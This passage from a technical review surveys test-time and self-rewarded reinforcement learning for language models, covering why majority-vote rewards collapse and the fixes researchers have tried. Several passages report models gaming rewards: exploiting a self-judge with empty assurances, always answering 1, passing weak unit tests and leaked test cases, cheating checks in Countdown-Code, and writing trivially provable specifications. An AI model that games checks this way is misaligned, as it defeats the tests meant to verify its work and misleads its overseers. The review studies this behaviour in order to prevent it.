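| TTC-RL | 50.8 | 41.7 | 85.1 | 58.4 |
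| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, before | 52.5 | 40.8 | 72.0 | 61.9 |
| TTRL | 65.8 | 55.8 | 86.8 | 62.4 |
| TTC-RL | 60.0 | 45.8 | 88.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before | 15.8 | 14.2 | 63.1 | 29.7 |
| TTRL | 20.8 | 20.0 | 74.6 | 29.7 |
| TTC-RL | 30.0 | 21.7 | 78.2 | 45.9 |

TTC-RL won eight of the 12 comparisons, but TTRL did much better on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which started as the strongest of the three models. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that the fixed collection of tasks had begun to limit TTC-RL. A strong model also tends to produce better votes for TTRL to learn from. TTC-RL also works for programming, where there is usually no single final answer to vote on. It raised Qwen3-8B from 13.7% to 29.3% on CodeElo, a set of competition programming problems.

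Running TTC-RL first and TTRL second gave Qwen3-8B its best results on all three maths benchmarks. The verified rewards in TTC-RL probably improved the votes that TTRL then learned from. The experiment doesn't show that known answers limit drift during TTRL, because that stage used none.

Models trained with TTC-RL could also lose skills that the verified reward doesn't test. Models trained for one kind of task did much worse on unrelated benchmarks than models trained for those benchmarks.

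### How many known answers prevent collapse?

The smallest effective share of verified rewards in these experiments was 1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in the ordinary way on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The current model judged its own solutions, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

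In a long training run, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging four models' verdicts did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answers to some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of problems and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

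That figure may not carry over to majority voting, because a logarithmic reward gives rare corrections unusually large weight. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward. If a judge that has the answer gives a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being right, the reward is −6.9. One corrected problem could outweigh about 70 small gains from exploiting the judge. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would have reduced this difference, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out.

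With majority voting, even a much larger share of verified rewards failed to prevent collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 base models for two passes through DAPO-17k, using true answers for a random 20% of problems and majority-vote pseudo-labels for the rest. Training still collapsed. It was stable when they removed every wrong pseudo-label, which suggests that the wrong pseudo-labels caused the collapse. Training on only the problems with true answers also worked better than adding the pseudo-labelled ones.

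The paper's own method, CARE, uses the same 20% of labels more selectively, because some labels change an update much more than others. Suppose five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer. A true label reverses all eight advantages if the other three are correct, but only sets them to zero, which is half as large a change, if none is correct. CARE trains small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and how much a label would change the update. It then requests labels where they should matter most, keeps the votes it rates as reliable and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six maths benchmarks, using each run's best version.

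| Model | Votes only | 20% labelled at random | 20% labelled by CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE's training was stable, but someone has to supply the requested answers while the model trains. This is practical for a fixed batch when an expert is available, but much harder for a live service.

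*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that known answers help most when they guide the choice of unlabelled problems. In ordinary training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% after learning from 1,000 labelled problems, and 39.2% when 3,000 problems with majority-vote answers were added. TRAPO instead tracks how the agreement rate on each unlabelled problem changes, and keeps the problems whose curves resemble the accuracy curves of the labelled ones. It reached 42.6% with the same data. *GeoMin* (2026) compares features of correct and incorrect rollouts on labelled problems to judge the majority votes on unlabelled ones, and reports beating fully labelled training with 10% of the labels.

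A rough calculation helps to explain why simple interleaving can fail. Suppose a share s of problems have known answers. A policy that always answers 1 earns about 1 − s on average, because it scores almost nothing on those problems. A policy that tries to solve everything earns (1 − s)g + sa, where g is its agreement rate and a its accuracy on the labelled problems. The shortcut pays more whenever

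s < (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a).

With 70% agreement and 50% accuracy, known answers would have to make up at least 37.5% of the problems to remove the incentive. If agreement rose to 95%, 9% would be enough. This calculation ignores GRPO's division and how hard the shortcut is to learn, so these percentages are not recommended settings. They suggest that known answers are most needed early, while the model's votes are still split.

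Interleaving problems with known answers also does not change the reward for a wrong majority on a live question, so any correction has to come through the shared weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that a parameter that pushes all answers the same way receives the voting signal from every problem, while a parameter specific to one problem receives only that problem's share. Known answers should therefore counter a habit such as always answering 1 more effectively than they counter a mistake specific to one question.

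### Incomplete tests and unfamiliar questions

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. If every test of a sorting function uses a list that is already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged receives full reward. Hübotter and colleagues removed training tasks with fewer than five unit tests for this reason. They also found that the prompts in two programming benchmarks contained some, and often all, of the private test cases. A model could then pass by handling each listed case separately, so they removed those cases from the prompts.

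Models differ in how readily they exploit an imperfect check. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat one during reinforcement learning. Among the other six, cheating became more common after training on about 15,600 example solutions, even though only 1.2% of those cheated. A system that doesn't cheat a weak check at first may therefore start to if its later training data include a small share of successful cheats.

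Formal proofs have a similar weakness, because the checker tests only the statement it receives. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can write weak or empty specifications that are easy to prove and don't capture what the program should do. A safer design takes the specification from the user or a separate system and does not reward the policy for making the specification easier to prove.

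Problems with known answers can also be too unlike the live questions to help. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 problems from other subjects, using votes as the reward for both. It averaged 48.9% on three non-maths benchmarks. When they based the maths rewards on the true answers instead, that average fell to 45.8%, although the maths average rose from 34.3% to 35.2%. Adding true answers had mixed results with other self-rewards. TRAPO's selection of unlabelled problems raised the non-maths average to 56.9%.

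Rewards on labelled problems can look normal while the policy exploits the reward on unlabelled ones. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports occasional cases of this, some of which ended in collapse. The attempted fixes included giving no judge reward to programs shorter than four lines, but these fixes sometimes left every response with zero reward, and the model still collapsed. In a live service, the stored tasks need to be updated so that they continue to resemble current requests. TTC-RL's selection step can find suitable tasks only if the collection contains them.

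## Can filtering by confidence keep out wrong labels?

An answer with 60 votes out of 64 is more likely to be right than one with 12, so vote counts provide some information even without an outside check. *RESTRAIN* (2025) measured this in a training run, not at test time, after Qwen3-4B-Base had trained for 510 steps on the DAPO problems with the paper's own label-free method. The majority answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its vote count fell. A confidence filter uses this pattern to choose which pseudo-labels the model learns from.

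### Dropping, down-weighting and skipping

A hard filter drops every question whose agreement rate is below a threshold. Similarly, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive rewards only when the consensus is strong enough. It also uses negative rewards to suppress unlikely answers.

A soft weight keeps a low-agreement question but shrinks its update. If the weight equals the agreement rate, for example, a question with 30% agreement counts a third as much as one with 90%. A system can also skip the update on such a question but keep sampling answers to it, so that the question can return to training later.

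In an invented example, a model labels 100 questions by majority vote and gets 70 right. A hard filter keeps the 60 questions above a confidence threshold, 50 with right labels and 10 with wrong ones. Label accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, and the filter removes 20 of the 30 wrong labels and 20 of the 70 right ones.

Now suppose training makes the model's sampled answers agree more often on every question, without changing any majority answer. All 100 questions then pass the threshold, and label accuracy falls back to 70%. The 20 wrong labels that the filter had kept out enter training, now with strong majorities. This can happen even though the model never trained on the 40 excluded questions, because updates on the other 60 change the same weights.

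Keeping a fixed share of questions, such as the 60 with the highest agreement, would delay this decay as long as wrong majority answers still tended to have lower agreement than right ones. RESTRAIN avoids the decay by estimating each question's weight before training begins, but those weights can't reflect anything the model learns during training.

### Which answers carry the noise

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each problem and grouped the answers by number of votes. Answers with many votes were mostly right and those with few were mostly wrong, but accuracy varied widely in between. On 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, this uncertain range ran from about 6 to 44 votes.

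Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer is correct, given its share of the votes, are

prior odds × (how often correct answers have that share ÷ how often wrong answers do).

The ratio in brackets is far below 1 for rare answers and far above 1 for very common ones. For answers in between, it is close to 1, so the vote share hardly changes the odds.

These results concern individual answers. *Hi-TTRL* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sorted whole questions by agreement rate while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B adapted to AMC at test time. Questions with agreement below 25% were the least reliable, rather than those in the middle. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding, because a majority answer with 20% of the votes has about 13 out of 64, which falls within their uncertain range.

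GRPO gives these weak majorities more influence. If a fraction p of the rollouts agree with the majority answer, each of them has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 at 10% agreement, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. A large advantage for a rare success is useful when rewards come from true answers, because the rewarded answer is correct. Under a vote, few rewarded rollouts mean that the model's answers were scattered and the label is doubtful.

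The effect on a whole group is smaller than these figures suggest, because fewer rollouts give the majority answer when agreement is low. If p is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer, the total push towards that answer is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at 10% agreement and 0.5 at 50%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the push would be proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% agreement and 0.25 at 50%. Dividing therefore raises the push at 10% agreement from 36% to 60% of the push at 50%.

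Yu and colleagues' method, DDRL, has three parts. First, a filter chooses 32 of the 64 rollouts, at most half of them from the majority answer and the rest from the rarest answers. Second, every majority rollout gets a fixed advantage of +1 and every other rollout gets −1. Third, the adapted model generates 128 new responses to each question and is trained by supervised fine-tuning on some of those that match the new majority. The table shows average test-time accuracy (%) over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 as each part is added.

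| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 45.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| With the filter | 46.1 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| With fixed advantages too | 47.0 | 41.5 | 39.7 |
| With fine-tuning too | 52.9 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The filter alone made little difference to two of the three models. It stops the update from penalising common minority answers, some of which are right, but it still rewards the majority answer however weak the majority is. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the gain came from the fine-tuning, which reinforces the majority answer to every question, whether that answer is right or wrong.

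Xu and colleagues change the sampling instead. Their method draws half the rollouts and checks the agreement rate. If the rate is too low, it samples opening passages from a sharpened version of the model's distribution and has the model complete them. If the rate is too high, it uses a flattened version. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 42.3% under TTRL to 49.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and by 2.7 and 1.5 points for two Qwen3 models. However, sharpening raises agreement on doubtful questions without checking the answer, so the final agreement rate becomes a worse guide to whether the label is right.

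### Following each question over time

An agreement rate describes a single vote. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues followed each problem through whole test-time runs with no KL penalty, comparing its share of correct responses at the first three checkpoints with its share at the last five.

Across three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5% of the problems stayed reliably right, 21.6% degraded, and only 0.7% were learned. The definitions exaggerate this imbalance. A problem counted as degraded if it began with at least 50% correct responses and lost more than 20 percentage points. To count as learned, it had to rise from below 15% to at least 50%, so a problem that went from 20% to 100% did not qualify.

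The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. Its degraded problems lost 63 percentage points on average, so their final accuracy must have averaged 37% or below. Even if every other category had finished at its upper limit, overall accuracy could have reached only about 45%, but Lin and colleagues report 52.1%. In Wang and colleagues' test-time experiments, the same model still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial vote had got right. TTRL clearly damages some answers, but probably fewer than the Llama figure suggests.

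The study's most useful idea is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's majority answer changed. It tends to rise early in training, while several answers compete, and then fall as one takes over. Lin and colleagues found that it fell before accuracy did. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had collapsed, apparently counting only problems the model ended up getting wrong. A falling flip rate is therefore a sign that correct answers may be about to disappear from the samples, and it can be calculated without known answers. But the flip rate also falls when the right answer wins, so it can't show whether a label is settling on the right answer or a wrong one.

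Their method, TTRL-Guard, measures the flip rate over five steps and uses it in three interventions:

- **Smaller updates for unstable labels.** The weight on a problem is (1 − 0.5 × flip rate) × c. The factor c is 0.7 if agreement is above 60% while the flip rate is above 0.3. It is 0.85 if the flip rate has never passed 0.3 and average agreement is above 60%, since an answer that never faced competition may be an entrenched mistake. Otherwise c is 1.
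- **Rewards for strong minorities.** When the flip rate is above 0.3, any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward. The training loss becomes (1 − b) × majority loss + b × minority loss, where b grows with the flip rate up to 0.3.
- **Skipped updates after a contest.** If a problem's flip rate has ever passed 0.3 and its average agreement over the last five steps is above 50%, the algorithm skips its update 70% of the time. It skips at most a quarter of the problems at any step.

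If a problem's majority answer changed at two of the last five steps and agreement is now 70%, the flip rate is 0.4 and the weight is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The formula shrinks the weight when the flip rate is high, although the abstract describes it as shrinking when the flip rate falls. The weight has to multiply the loss, as it does in the method's combined objective, because GRPO's reward normalization would cancel it if it only multiplied the rewards.

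The minority reward resembles the bonus for rare answers, except that it excludes answers with less than a quarter of the votes. It can also go to a popular wrong answer. The rule for skipping updates likewise applies whether the winning answer is right or wrong, but skipping does little harm when the model already gives the right answer most of the time.

Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with CoVerRL and SCOPE. CoVerRL uses a learned checker. SCOPE, as Yang and colleagues describe it, combines confidence in individual reasoning steps with votes within subgroups. The table shows average test-time accuracy, in percent, across four maths benchmarks.

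| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| CoVerRL | 27.6 | 43.3 | 58.0 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| Smaller updates only | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Minority rewards only | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| Skipped updates only | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat TTRL with all three models, but SCOPE did slightly better than TTRL-Guard with Llama and almost as well with Qwen3-4B. About two thirds of TTRL-Guard's gain over TTRL with Qwen2.5-7B came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, equivalent to solving two or three more of its 30 problems.

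The effect on degradation was larger. The share of MATH-500 problems that got worse, including those with milder declines, fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of problems newly learned stayed at 1% or less, so the method mainly limits damage. Each step took only 3.8% longer with Llama, and it took 29.3% less time with Qwen2.5-7B because skipped updates saved computation.

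Lin and colleagues found that TTRL-Guard works best when the model starts with an accuracy of about 30% to 70%. Below that range, correct answers are often too rare to preserve, and above it, few labels are at risk. They also warn that settings chosen on one dataset may work less well on another. An operator who has only unlabelled questions can't easily tell when the settings need to change.

### Reweighting by vote reliability

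A weak majority could also be an accident of sampling. Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO to address this problem. It uses direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO. For each question, it forms eight pairs, each with a response that gives the chosen answer and one that doesn't.

Let ν measure how strongly the model being updated favours the first response in a pair over the second, relative to the model before the update. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no change. Within each question, a pair's weight is proportional to

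ν^(1/β), with β = 2 × agreement rate.

Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.4. At 100% agreement, β is 2 and the weights are 59% and 41%. At 25% agreement, β is 0.5 and the weights are 80% and 20%. Lower agreement shifts weight to the first pair, which the model already satisfies. That pair requires less change, so a low-agreement vote tends to produce a smaller update.

This protection is absent at the start of each round because the model and its reference are identical. ν is therefore 0.5 for every pair, and the weights are equal whatever the agreement rate. The weights diverge only as later updates in the same round change the model.

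PC-Dr.DPO also stores the responses to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, this raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. Storing responses reduces forgetting, but if the unanimous answer was wrong, the model trains on it even when a later vote picks the correct one.

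Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark at test time. In their results table, these 24 are made up of 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. The most valuable wins were on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 45.3%, compared with 10.9% under TTRL, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 45.8%, while TTRL collapsed.

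To isolate the effect of the agreement rate, they also kept β constant for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. Adjusting β seems to help, although the AMC result comes from only 83 problems.

After the first round, the published method scores each response by how much the previous update raised the response's log-probability, adds up the scores for each final answer and uses the answer with the highest total as the label. This raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH-500 compared with counting votes. However, it also favours whatever the last update reinforced, so it could speed up the feedback loop when that update was wrong.

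### Does the answer survive rephrasing?

More rollouts of the same question can't correct a mistake that the model prefers, but a different wording sometimes can. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, have the model answer each question 16 times as written. In another 16 rollouts, the model first rewrites the question and then answers its own version. If an answer has share p of the original rollouts and share q of the reworded ones, its score is the harmonic mean

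2pq ÷ (p + q).

Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on the original question but 10% after rewording, while the right answer gets 30% both times. Adding the shares would favour the wrong answer, 70 to 60. The harmonic mean is 17% for the wrong answer and 30% for the right one, so the right answer becomes the label.

The method assumes that rewording a question hardly changes the probability of a correct answer but does change that of a wrong one. In the models that Wang, Huang and colleagues examined, correct answers stayed the same more often than wrong ones. But a model with a misconception about the subject may give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. If the wrong answer had won 60% of the votes both times, its score would have been 60%. A model that answered 1 to every question would get a perfect score.

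At test time, Self-Harmony ranked first in 28 of 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks, counting ties, and none of its runs failed. Its rivals had the same number of rollouts. If a rival's accuracy fell sharply after its peak, the table gives the peak, while Self-Harmony's scores all come from the end of training. One of its largest gains over voting was on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.4%.

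The harmonic mean accounts for only part of this. When the researchers kept the rewording but used ordinary majority votes, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.5% to 77.3% with Qwen3-4B-Base and from 79.8% to 79.0% with Qwen3-8B-Base. *Timbre* (2026) derives a weighted version of the harmonic rule that doesn't require the correct answer to be equally likely under both wordings, but the rule would still choose a wrong answer that is popular under both.

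### Does high agreement keep its meaning?

A confidence threshold is useful only while confident answers are usually right, and test-time evidence on whether they are is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' AMC run, questions with at least 75% agreement gradually became the largest group, and accuracy on them stayed high. But by the end of Wang and colleagues' failed run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, a fixed threshold would have admitted nearly every wrong label.

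*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured the change in confidence more precisely, though it used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The model's confidence changed much more. The researchers rescaled its confidence at the start so that the average roughly matched its accuracy. After five rounds, average confidence on the same scale was 4.9 points higher than accuracy. Among the most confident fifth of answers, which a confidence filter would be most likely to keep, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

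Filtering may even speed up this decay. When the model trained only on the more confident half of its answers, its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when it trained on a random half. The filtered result comes from a single run, but the mechanism is plausible because the filter selects the answers the model is already most sure of.

Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to training the model on each answer twice and leaving out unlikely tokens during sampling. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the update is zero on average. Removing the repeat training and the sampling restriction kept the entropy of the model's answers flat in one run. This would not be enough for TTRL, whose reward is designed to favour the majority answer.

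*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with rewards verified against true answers also makes models overconfident, because it concentrates probability on responses that earn the reward.

Some of this can be corrected without labels. Sumit and colleagues rescaled the model's confidence after each round so that its average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. In all but one of the variants they tested, this brought calibration error within one percentage point of what they achieved using true answers. A similar correction might keep a threshold on the model's token probabilities useful for longer. But it would not reliably rank a confident mistake below a hesitant correct answer, and it can't recover information from a vote in which every rollout agrees.

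*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence that matches how often it gives each answer. The models were overconfident at first, and their stated confidence moved closer to their accuracy during training. This works when answer frequency is a good guide to correctness. If TTRL were also making a wrong answer more frequent, the model would learn to state more confidence in it.

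### Confident mistakes and neglected questions

Filters that use only vote counts or flip rates can catch a wrong label when the model's answers vary, but not when it consistently makes the same mistake. In the invented example, the 10 wrong labels that passed the threshold were the ones with the strongest support. They are also the hardest to correct later, because the right answer appears in few rollouts.

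Some methods use questions with high agreement to help with those where agreement is low, for example by training a checker on answers from the first group and applying it to the second. *TRUER* (2026) points out that the checker can then learn errors from an incorrect consensus. *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, instead has the model compare a summary of one solution for each answer and choose the most convincing. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with TTRL. This method can select a correct minority answer, but only if the model can recognise better reasoning than it usually produces.

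Filters also leave hard questions with fewer updates. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so a filter that works well will exclude mostly hard problems. But half of the 40 excluded questions in the example had the correct majority, and the model still has room to improve on these. A question with 95% agreement gives less than half the total push of one with an evenly split vote, so a strict threshold reduces drift partly because the model learns less.

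*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) postpones the most uncertain questions to later rounds instead of dropping them. This helps if what the model learns from the easier questions changes its answers to the harder ones. If training has only made its answers more consistent, a postponed question that had a wrong label returns with the same label and more votes for it. A tool check or better results on similar problems with known answers would be stronger evidence than a higher agreement rate that a postponed question is ready for training.

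## How many updates, on how many problems, are safe?

A confidence filter relies on signals that training can distort. An update budget avoids this because the operator decides in advance how many updates to make, and on how many problems, before freezing the weights. Choosing the budget is difficult because one that is safe for one model can ruin another.

| What the budget caps | How it limits drift | What it leaves open |
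|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Gives the vote fewer chances to reinforce itself | A few dozen updates can be enough to entrench a wrong answer |
| Distinct problems | Makes a shortcut that covers every problem less likely to take over | Wrong majorities on the problems that remain |
| Rollouts per problem | Changes how consistently the vote picks the model's favourite answer | Experiments disagree on whether more rollouts help or harm |
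| KL divergence from the original model | Limits the distance moved, whatever the cause | Changes on prompts outside the measurement |
| Parameters or tokens updated | Restricts the kinds of change that training can make | Harmful changes within the restriction |

### Counting updates

Papers usually count steps, where one step is a round of sampling and voting on a batch of problems and can contain several weight updates. In the long runs by He and colleagues, the model lasted about 1,000 steps with one update per step, but no more than 20 steps with 64 small updates per step. The two runs lasted for a similar number of updates, about 1,000 and at most 1,280, even though their step counts differed about 50-fold.

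He and colleagues blame outdated votes for the early failure, but the optimiser may also have contributed. Adam, the usual choice, rescales gradients so that an update on one problem can move the weights about as far as an update on 64. Many updates on a few problems each can therefore move the model much further than one update on all of them. Whatever the cause, limiting the number of steps does little to limit how far the model moves unless the learning rate and the number of updates per step are also fixed.

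The right cap on rollouts is less clear. In ordinary training, He and colleagues found that more rollouts hastened collapse. At test time, Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to 83 AMC problems and found that pseudo-labels and accuracy both became steadier as they raised the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 to 64. That model started at 46.8% accuracy, so a more reliable vote would often have picked the right answer instead of reinforcing a wrong one.

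### The number of problems

The clearest evidence for limiting the number of problems comes from an experiment that held the number of updates constant. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes as the reward, using random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 updates with 32 problems per update, for a total of 19,200 problems counting repeats. Training therefore went through the smallest subset 600 times and the largest about once.

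The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When He and colleagues repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 nats with 32 problems (almost certainly an average per token) and about twice that with 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises individual answers when the set is small, but changes its behaviour as a whole when the set is large. A simpler explanation may be that the model visits each problem more often in a small set, so the votes become unanimous and learning stops sooner.

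In this setup, a divergence cap between 0.06 and 0.11 nats would have separated the stable run from the collapsed one. That is a narrow range to base a budget on, and He and colleagues measured the divergence only on the training problems.

They also compared four maths datasets of roughly 8,000 to 56,000 problems, with one pass through each. Reward hacking occurred only on the two largest. But at 64 problems per update, one pass takes about 125 updates on the smallest dataset and 875 on the largest, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more problems from that of more updates.

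### Why many problems fail together

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why 512 problems are more dangerous than 32. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, by Peize Ding, proposes that the danger comes from parameters that push the answers to every problem in the same direction.

In the simplest version of the theory, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of +, and it has two parts:

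logit = the problem's own parameter + λ × a shared parameter.

The coupling, λ, measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. The shared parameter could represent a language model's habit, such as favouring short answers or a particular number.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −. Their votes push the shared parameter in opposite directions and cancel out. Then, by chance, one batch moves the parameter slightly towards +. Votes on the problems that lean towards + become more decisive and push harder, while votes on the others push less. The two sides no longer cancel, so the parameter moves further towards +. With votes of three, this feedback continues until the leading answers reach a probability of about 79%. Beyond that point, the problems resist a common push instead of amplifying it.

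The model also becomes more confident on each problem through that problem's own parameter, which eventually ends the danger. But with N problems, each of these parameters receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it. More problems therefore give a shared bias longer to grow. If it grows enough, it flips the model's answers on the problems where it leaned the other way, and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

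The number of problems at which this becomes likely is approximately

critical number = Λ ÷ (λ² × G), where G = ln(F* ÷ F).

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the average push from a vote of three on a problem whose leading answer has probability p. F* is the maximum of F, 0.0962. Λ is a constant that Ding estimated to be about 2.6 from simulations.

For example, an initial logit of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62.2%, so F is 0.0576 and G is ln(0.0962 ÷ 0.0576), or 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is 2.6 ÷ (0.01 × 0.514), or about 506 problems. Simulations with these settings gave 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% in a run below the threshold. In a run above it, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, while the self-reward approached its maximum.

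The result is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but this is a coincidence. The coupling of 0.1 is an assumption, and its value for a real language model is unknown. A coupling of 0.2 lowers the threshold to about 126 problems, and 0.05 raises it to about 2,000. Initial confidence matters just as much, since the threshold rises from about 506 to 4,500 if the leading answers start at 73% instead of 62%. Batch size has less effect. Making the batch 16 times larger only raised the simulated threshold from 355 to 765.

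Larger voting groups also raise the threshold in this theory, but He and colleagues found that more rollouts hasten collapse. Either the theory leaves out something important about language models, or the extra rollouts in those experiments caused harm in another way.

Shared parameters can also protect a model. If learning one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, all the problems leave the uncertain range sooner. In the example above, a protective coupling of only about 0.045 would remove the limit. This may be why some models tolerate large datasets, but it can make a model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

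Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The standard network collapsed more often with more problems or a higher sampling temperature. A modified version never collapsed. It subtracted its output for the input with the halves swapped from its output for the original input, which cancels any push common to all inputs. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. This is good evidence for the mechanism.

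Predicting which networks would fail was much harder. The best forecast from measurements before training was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and almost all its errors were missed collapses. One network that the theory rated as stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The couplings changed during training in some networks, and a real network has many shared directions.

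Rewarding the small Transformer for keeping its answers balanced across problems stopped it from giving the same answer to every problem. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because it learned a different rule, unrelated to the task, that kept its answers balanced.

### Are small test sets safe?

He et al. conclude that self-reward is safe at test time, when the set of problems is small. To test this directly, they adapted Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 40 AMC problems. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which was not part of the training.

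Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025 is a counterexample. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell to zero accuracy on just 30 problems, and all four methods they tried in this setting collapsed, including their own.

The DAPO rows in the table come from He and colleagues' work with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the other rows come from Wang and colleagues' TTRL runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The step counts for the TTRL runs are calculated from the published batch sizes and numbers of passes, counting only full batches.

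| Problems | Steps | Updates per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 from DAPO | 600 | 1 | Stable |
| 512 from DAPO | 600 | 1 | Collapsed |
| 30 from AIME 2024 | 240 | 6 | 2.9% → 3.3% |
| 30 from AIME 2025 | 240 | 6 | 0.8% → collapse |
| 500 from MATH-500 | 600 | 8 | 50.7% → 62.3% |
| 1,351 from MMLU-Pro maths | 3,360 | 8 | 39.5% → 10.9% |

Initial accuracy explains the AIME 2025 failure better than the number of steps does, because the same model went through the same number of steps on AIME 2024 without collapsing. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five models on both AIME sets. Only the two runs that started below 1% accuracy collapsed; the other eight started at 2.4% or above.

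A run could avoid collapse and still perform poorly. Two of those eight runs finished at 3.3%, or one problem in 30. The models had probably settled on one answer to each problem, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

The choice of model may matter too. In He and colleagues' ordinary training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached the maximum self-reward by step 180, while versions of Qwen with extra mathematical or reasoning training kept learning for longer. Wang and colleagues used half of He and colleagues' learning rate but made six updates after each vote on AIME, which can still move the weights further than one update at the full rate.

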